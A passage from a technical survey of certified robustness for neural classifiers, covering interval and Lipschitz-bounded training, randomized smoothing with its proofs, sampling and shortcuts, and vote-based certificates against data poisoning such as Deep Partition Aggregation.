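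Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because researchers commonly tune their methods on the same test images they use to report results. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated their search with separate images for tuning, every method gave worse combinations of clean and certified accuracy at 2/255.

### Why loose bounds can train better networks

Linear bounds prove far more than intervals on a trained network, but Melis and colleagues report that training methods with tighter relaxations consistently do worse than interval training. CROWN-IBP's results at 8/255 fit that pattern.

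Two of the several explanations researchers have offered concern how easily gradient descent can reduce the loss. According to Mao and colleagues, *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) argues that tighter relaxations make the loss less smooth, and Jovanović and colleagues (2022) argue that the loss becomes discontinuous and too sensitive to small changes in the weights.

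A small change in a neuron's input limits can make its linear lower bound jump. Suppose the lower limit is −1 and the upper limit is near 1. A common rule gives the bound slope 1 if the upper limit is farther from zero than the lower limit, and slope 0 otherwise. If a training step moves the upper limit from 0.99 to 1.01, the bound's value at −1 jumps from 0 to −1, while the interval for the neuron's output changes only from [0, 0.99] to [0, 1.01].

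Another explanation is that interval training produces networks whose interval bounds are tight. At a budget of 2/255, the interval-trained network had a certified accuracy of 55.99% and an attacked accuracy of 56.10%, so only 0.11% of inputs withstood the attacks but could not be certified. But bounds this tight severely restrict the weights. Mao and colleagues found that, at small budgets, the methods with the best certified accuracy had the loosest bounds, which helps explain why SABR and MTL-IBP improve on pure interval training. At large budgets, the relationship was unclear.

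The apparent disadvantage of training with tighter bounds is also less general than it first seemed. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, CROWN-IBP, which uses tighter bounds, was slightly ahead of pure interval training in the first comparison. In the second, its lead was about 5 points of certified accuracy and 7 points of clean accuracy, so some of the apparent disadvantage was due to poor tuning. SABR and MTL-IBP, which use only interval bounds, are still ahead of both CROWN-IBP and pure interval training.

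### Bounding the Lipschitz constant

Another way to get certificates is to limit how quickly the network's scores can change. Let F(x) be the list of class scores. F has Lipschitz constant L, measured in L2, if

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖ for all inputs x and x′.

Let M be the gap between the winning score and the runner-up. The gap between the winner and any rival is the dot product of F with a vector that has 1 in the winner's place, −1 in the rival's and 0 elsewhere. This vector has length √2, and a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. An input change δ therefore alters the gap by at most √2·L‖δ‖, and the label cannot change if

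‖δ‖ < M/(√2·L).

For example, if the scores are 2.0, 1.3 and 0.4 and L is 1, then M is 0.7 and the certified radius is 0.7/1.414, or about 0.495. The smallest change that produces a tie lowers the first score by 0.35 and raises the second by 0.35, which moves the scores a distance of about 0.495.

A large gap does not by itself imply robustness, because multiplying every score by 10 raises both M and L tenfold and leaves the radius unchanged. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network had a gap of 10.2 on the image, but a change of about 0.07 in L2 norm was enough to close it. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

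Computing L exactly is NP-hard, so designers multiply the layers' constants instead. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch a vector, and for a ReLU it is 1. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) notes that the product is often much too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With the scores above, using 4 would reduce the radius from 0.495 to 0.12. Twenty layers with a constant of 1.5 each would give a product above 3,000.

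### Keeping the constant at 1

Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem. They rotate or reflect vectors without changing their lengths, so they and their products have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The activation functions should preserve length too. ReLU never stretches a difference, but it erases negative values, so useful signals can shrink from layer to layer. Many Lipschitz networks instead use MaxMin, which sorts each pair of values. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) adds that orthogonal layers keep gradients from vanishing during training.

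An ordinary gradient step would make an orthogonal matrix W non-orthogonal. Some methods add a penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix, but this only keeps W close to orthogonal. Others compute W from unrestricted parameters θ by a formula such as exp(θ − θᵀ), which always gives an orthogonal matrix. In two dimensions, this formula gives a rotation, and training adjusts the angle.

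LipNeXt, which Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) designed to scale to billions of parameters, updates the orthogonal matrices directly. Each step multiplies a matrix by a small rotation, which a few terms of the exponential series approximate well. Once per pass through the data, the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove accumulated errors. LipNeXt also avoids convolutions, the sliding filters that most image networks use to combine neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues proved that a filter on a single channel preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image, with or without flipping its sign. They therefore use shifts instead, and the orthogonal matrices combine the shifted values.

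Even with L set to 1, training has to widen the gaps to make the certificates large. For a radius of 0.14, the gap must exceed √2 × 0.14, or about 0.2. One suitable loss is max(0, √2·Lε − M), where M now stands for the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. Certifying an image then takes a single run of the network. By comparison, Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify their selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255.

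### What Lipschitz networks achieve

The table gives CIFAR-10 results from Hu and colleagues, with certified accuracy in percent at three L2 radii. AOL is a 2022 design with nearly orthogonal layers.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
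| LipNeXt with generated images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without extra data, AOL certifies the most images at the largest radius, but its clean accuracy is over 13 points below LipNeXt's. Adding computer-generated training images improves every figure. Clean accuracy reaches 92.7%, slightly above the 91.27% of the ordinary seven-layer network, which had no extra data. Generated images are unlikely to help indefinitely. Brau and colleagues cite an experiment in which each doubling of the training set added only about 5% to certified accuracy.

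These L2 figures look better than the L∞ ones partly because the budgets differ. An L2 certificate needs a radius of at least 0.43 to cover the whole L∞ budget of 2/255. Even at a radius of 0.42, LipNeXt's best certified accuracy is 55.8%, below AD-CERT's 65.08%.

Designers can also bound the network's L∞ Lipschitz constant, L, directly. A perturbation of size ε can then change each score by at most Lε, so the certified radius is M/(2L). SortNet, from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), uses this approach. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, it still has the best result at 8/255, with 54.84% clean accuracy and 40.39% certified accuracy. At 2/255, its certified accuracy is 56.94%, lower than AD-CERT's.

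Transformers are harder to build with a bounded Lipschitz constant. The products in standard attention let its output change arbitrarily fast as its input changes, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have designed replacements with a finite constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks.

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of larger photographs, a LipNeXt network with two billion parameters has a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 0.14. An earlier network with 86 million parameters reached 40.7% with the help of generated images, so the much larger network gained little at this radius. LipNeXt is still about 15 points behind randomized smoothing here, although its certificates do not depend on random sampling. For a radius of 1, Hu and colleagues trained a separate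 network, which had a lower clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with a certified accuracy of 14.2% for the earlier Lipschitz network they list.

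## Statistical guarantees from random noise

Randomized smoothing runs a network on many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote. The certificate depends only on how the votes split, so the network can have any architecture and any weights. With networks far too large for a verifier to analyse, randomized smoothing reaches a certified accuracy of about 60% on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 1, far above LipNeXt's.

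The network f is called the base classifier. The noise added to each input number is Gaussian (bell-curve) with standard deviation σ, called the noise level. The vote share p_A is the probability that f gives label A to a noisy copy of the input x, and the smoothed classifier g returns the label with the largest share. The certificate covers only g, so f may be as fragile as before.

### From privacy to robustness

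In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018), Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues took the idea from research on protecting databases. A randomized program is differentially private if changing one record barely changes the distribution of its outputs. The probability that the output falls in any given set with one version of the database is at most eᵃ times the probability with the other, plus b, where a and b are small. Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records.

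Suppose the winning label has an average score of p_A and its closest rival p_B. Under the privacy condition, an allowed change can lower the winner's score to no less than (p_A − b)/eᵃ and raise the rival's to no more than eᵃp_B + b. The winner therefore stays ahead if

p_A > e²ᵃp_B + (1 + eᵃ)b.

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = L√(2 ln(1.25/b))/a meets the condition for changes of L2 length up to L, provided a is at most 1. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the largest certified radius is about 0.195, at about a = 0.95 and b = 0.065.

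The resulting system, PixelDP, produced the first certificates for a large ImageNet network. It certified about 60% accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.1. Its clean accuracy was 8.5 points below the original network's 77.5%.

### The exact radius

The privacy argument gives a valid radius, but a much smaller one than the votes justify. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the vote shares alone can support:

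R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. If p_B is unknown, we can replace it with its upper bound, 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.64, more than three times the privacy argument's radius for the same votes. If the other votes are spread over several labels and the closest rival has 5%, the radius rises to 0.73.

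The proof starts with an adversary who moves x by a change δ of length d. This shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ without changing its shape. Before the shift, f gave label A to a share p_A of the cloud. Since f could be any function, we have to consider the worst case, where the region labeled A contains the least of the new cloud among all regions that contain a share p_A of the old one.

To find that region, compare the two clouds' densities at each point z. The new density divided by the old one is

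exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − d²/(2σ²)),

which depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and grows with that distance. The worst region therefore takes the points with the lowest ratio first and keeps adding points until it holds p_A of the old cloud. Statisticians know this step as the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which dates from 1933. The resulting region is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ.

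Along the direction of δ, the old cloud is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ, so the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The new cloud's centre is closer to the boundary by d. The half-space therefore contains

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

of the new cloud, and label A keeps at least this share of the votes whatever f is. In the example, a change of length 0.3 leaves label A with at least 75% of the votes. The guaranteed share reaches one half at d = 0.64.

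By the same argument, a rival's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ). Label A stays ahead as long as its lower bound exceeds the rival's upper bound, and solving this inequality for d gives the formula for R. Prediction sets and classifiers corrected by logical rules can also use these bounds on the shares.

No method can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone, because a base classifier with a flat boundary can have those shares and change its label just beyond R. Smoothing therefore gives the exact radius for a linear classifier. In the earlier example with weights (3, 4) and a score of 8, noise with σ = 1 gives the scores a standard deviation of 5. The vote share is Φ(8/5), or about 94.5%, and the formula gives the same radius as the direct calculation, 1.6. For a deep network, the true radius of g may be larger than R.

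### Estimating the votes

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues first classify 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then classify 100,000 fresh copies to estimate its share. They use fresh copies because the label may have won the first batch partly by luck, and counting those votes again would then overstate its share.

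From the second count they compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, the share at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have a probability of only 0.1%. The certificate therefore has the usual confidence level of 99.9%. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get label A, the bound is 0.897, and at σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.632 instead of 0.641. With 900 votes out of 1,000, the bound is about 0.867 and the radius about 0.56.

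Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. If all 100,000 copies agree, the bound p satisfies p¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.001, which gives p = 0.99993 and a radius of about 3.8σ. Even a classifier that gives every input the same label, whose true radius is infinite, cannot get a larger certificate. The limit is about 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and 4.35σ with a million, so using ten times as many copies adds only about half a σ.

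If the lower bound is 0.5 or less, the system abstains from certifying. It can also abstain from an ordinary prediction when the two leading labels have similar counts. On ImageNet, at σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

An adversary can exploit abstention. A change slightly smaller than the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie without reversing it, so the system abstains most of the time. The certificate rules out a wrong majority, but a limited sample may be too small to identify the right one. To prevent this, a defender would need to certify the smaller radius within which label A keeps a clear lead.

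### Results on ImageNet

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but an ordinary network performs badly on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the network was trained without noise, smoothing at σ = 0.5 certified the correct label for only 0.4% of ImageNet photographs, even at a radius of zero. Training on noisy images raised this to 56.5%.

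Cohen and colleagues trained a 50-layer network that way and certified 49% accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5. A change of this size could alter one colour value by 127 brightness steps, or 1,000 values by about 4 steps each. SmoothAdv, also from 2019, trained the base classifier against attacks on the smoothed one and raised certified accuracy at that radius to 56%.

The largest improvement came from denoised smoothing, in which a second network removes the noise from each noisy copy before the classifier labels it. The denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier f, so the theorem applies unchanged. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, make very good denoisers. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined an existing diffusion model with an existing classifier, without retraining either,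 and reached 71% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, 14 points above the previous best.

The cleaner makes more mistakes as the noise gets stronger, and the classifier was not trained on the distorted images it produces. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) describes FT-CADIS, which trains the classifier further on cleaned images. The table shows the paper's comparison of ImageNet results in percent, using the best noise level for each radius. Clean accuracy is for the classifier used at radius 0.5.

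| Method | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP | 33.0 | 16.0 | – | – |
| Cohen and colleagues | 67.0 | 49.0 | 37.0 | 19.0 |
| SmoothAdv | 65.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 | 28.0 |
| Diffusion denoiser | 82.8 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 |
| FT-CADIS | 81.1 | 71.9 | 60.1 | 39.4 |

None of the 2025 and 2026 methods discussed below reports more than 71.9% at radius 0.5, so progress at that radius has been slow since 2022. The 0.8-point lead over the plain diffusion denoiser may be sampling error. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images because the procedure is so slow, and with that sample size a figure near 71% has a standard error of about 2 points. The gains of 6 points at radius 1 and 10 points at radius 2 are more convincing. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also finds that further training helps most at larger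 radii. On handwritten digits, it raised certified accuracy at radius 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%.

### Choosing the noise level

More noise raises the largest radius that can be certified but makes images harder to recognise. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 with a diffusion denoiser and 10,000 copies per image. At σ = 0.25, the classifier was right on 86.61% of images and certified 57.02% at radius 0.5, but it certified none at radius 1 because the largest radius it could certify was 3.2 × 0.25 = 0.8. At σ = 1, it certified 19.34% at radius 1, but its accuracy at radius zero fell to 47.98%.

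A natural remedy is to give each image its own noise level, but this breaks the proof unless it is done carefully. The theorem compares the votes at two points and assumes the same noise level at both. If the system uses σ = 0.25 at x and σ = 1 at a nearby x′, the votes at x guarantee nothing about the votes at x′.

Sun and colleagues solve this by smoothing the choice of noise level as well. One smoothed classifier picks σ from a short list, and a second uses that σ to label the image. Each has a certified radius, and within the smaller of the two, neither the noise level nor the label can change. If the radius is 0.9 for the label and 0.6 for the choice of σ, the final certificate is 0.6. Each stage may fail with probability 0.05%, so the total failure probability is at most 0.1%. The guarantee is proven in the same sense as in ordinary smoothing. Sun and colleagues also wrote the proof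 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The method takes 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 14.1, and its benefit depends on what it is compared with. Sun and colleagues compare it on ImageNet with Multiscale, an earlier method that also varies the noise, and report relative gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The table also includes the two fixed noise levels and gives certified accuracy in percent.

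| Noise level | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Fixed at 1 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

At every radius in the table, at least one fixed noise level does better than dual smoothing, so a fixed level is the better choice for someone who knows which radius matters. Dual smoothing is useful when one system has to cover a range of radii. On CIFAR-10 it also beat all three fixed levels at radius 2, with 6.65% against 4.89% for the best of them.

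The noise can also vary between pixels. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the noise on each input number by its own factor, which stretches the certified region in the directions with more noise. For two input numbers with factors 1 and 3, σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the region is an ellipse that reaches 0.64 in one direction and 1.92 in the other. An L2 adversary can choose the direction, so the smallest factor determines the L2 radius, which is only 0.64 here.

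For an L2 threat model, a fixed pattern of uneven noise has no advantage in principle over even noise. Uneven noise is the same as even noise at the smallest level plus extra noise on some pixels. Since the theorem allows f to be random, we can treat the extra noise as part of f, and ordinary smoothing then gives the same certificate.

Lin and colleagues nevertheless list 74.0% certified accuracy for the method on CIFAR-10 at radius 1, compared with 21.8% for ordinary smoothing. A gain that large must come from better base classifiers or from noise patterns fitted to individual images. Like a fitted noise level, a fitted pattern must be kept constant throughout the certified ball. Hong and colleagues argue separately that certification is sound when patterns are chosen at certification time, so the method's guarantee depends on both that argument and the theorem for fixed patterns.

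### The L∞ problem

Smoothing with Gaussian noise gives much weaker guarantees against an adversary who may change every pixel slightly. If d now stands for the number of input values, changing each one by ε gives an L2 change of ε√d, so an L2 radius of R guarantees an L∞ radius of only R/√d.

For a small colour photograph with 3,072 values, an L2 radius of 0.64 gives an L∞ radius of about 3 brightness steps. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, it gives less than half a step. Certifying the common L∞ limit of 8 steps on ImageNet would take an L2 radius of 12.2. Even if all 100,000 copies agreed, σ would have to be about 3.2 to reach that radius, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

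A cleverer analysis of the same votes would not help. Cohen and colleagues proved that for every change longer than R, some base classifier with the same vote shares changes its label, and this includes changes spread evenly over all the pixels. Other kinds of noise can do even worse. Hong and colleagues list the L∞ radius for noise spread evenly between −λ and λ as

2λ(1 − (3/2 − p_A)^(1/d)).

With 3,072 values and p_A = 0.9, this radius is about 40 times smaller than the Gaussian one for noise with the same standard deviation.

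High resolution does let a classifier tolerate a higher σ, because averaging each 4-by-4 block of a 224 × 224 image gives a 56 × 56 image with a quarter of the noise. This helps only to the extent that neighbouring pixels repeat the same information. The largest radius in Cohen and colleagues' main ImageNet results is 3, at which they certified 12% of images. That radius corresponds to just 2 brightness steps in L∞.

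### Faster certificates, and what they prove

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. At that speed, the full test set of 50,000 images would take more than 1,500 hours. An ordinary prediction with 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, so a system can answer fairly quickly if it doesn't need a certified radius each time.

Some methods save time by stopping early when the vote is clear. Checking a standard confidence bound after every batch would be unsound, because each check adds another chance of error. A confidence sequence avoids this problem because its bounds hold simultaneously at every stopping time. In Lin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, a 2024 method by Voracek based on such sequences took 1.2 seconds per image instead of 9.8, and certified 40.9% of images at radius 0.5 instead of 41.4%. The method still runs the base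 classifier on real noisy copies, and its certificates are proofs with a fixed error rate.

Laplace-Bridged smoothing, which Lin and colleagues propose, runs the network on the clean image alone. It measures how the network's internal features respond to tiny changes in the input and assumes they respond to the noise in the same proportion. This gives an approximate bell curve for the class scores, which the method converts into a simple distribution over class probabilities. It then draws 100,000 samples from that distribution, which takes far less computation than running the network. Certification took 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet, where direct sampling took 123.5. On a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, the time for one network fell from 691 seconds to 1.4.

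Lin and colleagues describe the result as a formal guarantee, but the radius is only an estimate. Their confidence bound covers the error from sampling the approximate distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. They prove that replacing the bell curve with the simple distribution is accurate when the scores vary little, but this result contains an unknown constant, and the radius does not account for it. The assumption of proportional response is also doubtful. It is accurate for small changes, but at σ = 0.5 a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is about 28 away from the original in L2 distance.

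In their own measurements on CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, direct sampling certified the correct label for 8.4% of images at radius zero, and Laplace-Bridged smoothing for 85.4%. With 100,000 copies, sampling error is far too small to explain the difference. For at least 77% of the images, Laplace-Bridged smoothing reported a majority for the correct label that direct sampling could not confirm. At radius 1, direct sampling certified 0% of images and Laplace-Bridged smoothing 75.2%.

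*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives a weaker guarantee, but a proven one. It trains a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean image. It then compares the predictions with real votes on held-out images and chooses a safety margin large enough to cover a set proportion of the network's overestimates. This is a form of conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to control an error rate. If the network predicts a 93% share and the margin is 5 points, the system uses 88%, which gives a radius of about 0.29 at σ = 0.25.

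One run of the network replaces 10,000 runs. Certified accuracy at radius zero on CIFAR-10 is 70.26%, compared with 70.88% for direct sampling. Preparing the training data takes so much computation that the method starts to save computation only after 50,000 to 100,000 queries.

The guarantee is marginal, and in the main experiments it allows an overstated vote share for up to one image in four. If all these failures fell among the 70% of images that count as correct and certified, more than a third of those certificates would be unsupported. Park and colleagues also test stricter limits on the failure rate, down to 1%.

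Another limitation of RRISE against an adversary is that its certificate covers only the smoothed classifier g, guaranteeing that g keeps its label throughout the ball. It doesn't cover a system that saves time by answering with the second network. Park and colleagues prove that the two usually agree on images that resemble the held-out ones, but an adversary can search for images on which they disagree. To have the certified protection, the system would still have to classify the altered image by voting over noisy copies.

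Another shortcut is to discard the noisy copies on which the model is uncertain, and Khilji and colleagues measured the error this causes. For a released CIFAR-10 model that kept only confident votes, incorrectly leaving the discarded copies out of the total gave 60.07% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. Including them gave a sound figure of 32.02%, below the 39.17% that smoothing achieved with no filter. Khilji and colleagues then searched for failures on 128 images and confirmed that the label changed inside the claimed radius for twelve of them.

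### Words instead of pixels

Hiding words at random works for text in a similar way to Gaussian noise, which makes no sense for words. Suppose a text has n words and the adversary may replace any m of them. The system keeps k words at random positions, masks the others, and classifies what is left. It repeats this many times and takes a vote among the results.

To see what the adversary can achieve, compare the original and altered texts when the same positions stay visible. If none of the replaced words is visible, the two masked texts are identical and get the same label. The replacement can therefore affect only the selections that include a replaced word, whose share is

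Δ = 1 − C(n − m, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. No label's vote share can change by more than Δ, so a label with more than 1/2 + Δ of the votes is safe.

For a text of 50 words with 5 visible, one replaced word gives Δ = 0.1, and a 60% majority is enough. Three replaced words give Δ = 0.28 and require about 78%. Six require almost 99%, and at seven Δ exceeds one half, so even a unanimous vote gives no guarantee. Showing fewer words would extend the guarantee but give the classifier less information. As with images, the system estimates the vote by sampling, so it needs a confidence bound.

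Randomly deleting words gives a guarantee against insertions, which masking does not cover because they shift the positions of later words. Suppose the system deletes each word independently with probability q, and the adversary has inserted r words. With probability qʳ, all the inserted words are deleted, and what remains has the same distribution as a randomly shortened copy of the original. So if a label's share of the predictions on shortened copies of the altered text exceeds 1 − qʳ/2, it must also be the majority label for the original. For q = 0.9 and r = 3, the threshold is about 64%, but the classifier sees only a tenth of the words on average.

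Smoothing needs more care when the output is not a label. A program that predicts another car's path might find that the car is likely either to turn now or to wait. Averaging the predictions over noisy inputs would produce a path between the two that no driver would take. In *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) instead sort the predictions into clusters and average within each. Using the same bounds on shifted noise clouds, they prove a minimum probability that the output stays within a set of regions, one for each chosen cluster. In a test with a drone that could take several routes around obstacles, their method led to 90% fewer collisions than earlier smoothing.

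### Why the average radius misleads

Researchers often rank smoothing methods by average certified radius, the mean radius over a test set, with wrong answers counted as zero. This score weights easy images heavily because Φ⁻¹ rises steeply near 1. Raising an image's vote share from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.76σ to its radius, while raising another's from 0.6 to 0.7 adds only 0.27σ.

A method can therefore score well by enlarging the certified radius of images that were already safe. Suppose one classifier certifies 40 of 100 images at a radius of 1.9 and fails on the rest, while another certifies 90 images at 0.8. The first has the higher average radius, 0.76 against 0.72, but the second protects 90 images against an adversary with a budget of 0.5, while the first protects 40.

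A useless classifier can even get the highest average radius if researchers compare results across noise levels. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* reports a record average radius of 2.886 on handwritten digits, at σ = 1. A program that labels every image "1" is right about a tenth of the time, and it gives the same answer for every noisy copy. With σ = 8 and 100,000 copies, each correct answer gets a radius of about 30, so the average is about 3. Comparing methods at the same σ prevents this, but the average still gives easy images extra weight. Sun and colleagues also note that no single model does best at every noise level, which one average cannot show. Certified accuracy at several radii avoids these problems, because each figure counts the images that are safe against changes up to a stated size.

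## Guarantees from splitting data and counting votes

In randomized smoothing, a change to the input affects every noisy copy at once, so the certificate has to bound how far the vote shares can shift. If a system instead keeps its voters separate, so that each malicious item can affect only one of them, counting votes is enough for a certificate. The items can be training examples or passages that a language model retrieves.

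A corrupted voter does the most damage by switching from the leading answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. An adversary who corrupts r voters can therefore reduce the lead by at most 2r, so the leading answer still wins if its lead is more than 2r. This holds whatever the malicious items contain and however the voters work.

Suppose 150 of 250 voters choose answer A, 60 choose answer B, and the other 40 are spread over other answers. If 44 of A's voters switch to B, A still wins by 106 to 104, but a 45th switch produces a tie at 105. The vote therefore tolerates 44 corrupted voters, or 45 if ties go to A. The count involves no random sampling, so the guarantee is certain.

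### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020) used this argument against poisoned training data in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. Their method, DPA, assigns each training example to one of k parts with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the example into a whole number. The remainder after dividing that number by k is the part's number. For images, the hash is the sum of the pixel values, so with 250 parts, an image with a sum of 100,007 goes into part 7. DPA trains one network on each part, and the networks vote on every new input.

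The hash must depend only on the example itself. If an example's part depended on its position in a list, inserting one image at the top would move all the others into different parts and could change every voter. Training must also be repeatable, so DPA sorts the examples in each part and fixes the random seed.

For a winning class c with n_c votes, the certificate is

ρ = ⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + t_c′))/2⌋,

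where the maximum is over all other classes c′, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. DPA settles ties in favour of the class with the lower number, so t_c′ is 1 if c′ has a lower number than c, and 0 otherwise. In the example this gives 44 or 45, as before.

The budget ρ counts insertions and deletions. Editing an example uses two units, because it amounts to deleting the old version and inserting a new one, which may land in a different part. A certificate of 44 therefore covers 44 inserted examples but only 22 edited ones.

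The defender can compute the certificate without a clean training set. If the defender's set is at most 44 insertions and deletions away from the clean one, the certificate covers the clean set and guarantees that training on it would have given the same label.

### What splitting costs

The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on handwritten digits (60,000 training images), CIFAR-10 (50,000) and German traffic signs (39,209). The last column gives the number of insertions and deletions at which certified accuracy is 50%.

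| Data set | Parts | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

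Voting works well on handwritten digits. With 3,000 parts, each network learns from about 20 images and is right only half the time, but their combined vote is right on 93% of test images. CIFAR-10 is much harder to learn from small samples. Going from 50 parts to 250 raises the largest possible certificate from 25 changes to 125, but it weakens the networks so much that the typical certificate shrinks from 9 changes (0.018% of the training set) to 5.

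The loss of accuracy is greater still on a task with 1,000 classes. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) tested DPA on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. A single network classified 52.5% of the test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 35.9% with three parts, which can tolerate at most one inserted image, and to 18.3% with 16 parts, which can tolerate at most eight. Computing time was less of a problem. Training all 16 networks took 2.9 hours instead of 5.3 because the smaller parts used narrower networks, although classifying 50,000 images took up to eight times as long.

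Some loss of this kind may be unavoidable. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if even the best learning method needs n clean examples to get a prediction right, no defence can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. The intuition is that if one example in n is poisoned, a sample of n examples will contain one poisoned example on average.

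They proved the conjecture for several idealised tasks. If it holds generally, DPA is within a constant factor of the best possible defence when its networks learn as efficiently as possible. Improving DPA then means finding networks that need less data. Changing only how the training images were varied (by cropping or recolouring, for example) doubled DPA's certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on traffic signs, without reducing accuracy.

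### Getting more from the same votes

If the adversary can change only labels, the voters can safely share the images. Levine and Feizi's version for this case learns visual features from all the images without their labels, and each voter then uses only the labels in its own part of the data. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, the vote classified 89.02% of test images correctly, and the median certificate covered 392 changed labels.

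Other methods keep the general threat model. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends DPA by letting the parts overlap in a controlled way and training more networks. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) instead uses votes that DPA wastes. After a first round, every network votes for whichever of the top two classes it scores higher. In the example, 40 voters chose neither A nor B. If 30 of them prefer A to B, the run-off result is 180 to 70, and the adversary must corrupt 55 voters instead of 45 to force a tie. The adversary could also try to eliminate A in the first round, so the certificate is the smaller of the bounds for the two rounds.

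With the CIFAR-10 training set split into 50 parts and up to 15 changes allowed, Finite Aggregation had a certified accuracy of 36.03%. Run-off voting reached 56.13% with a similar amount of training compute when it averaged the scores of 32 networks trained on each part.

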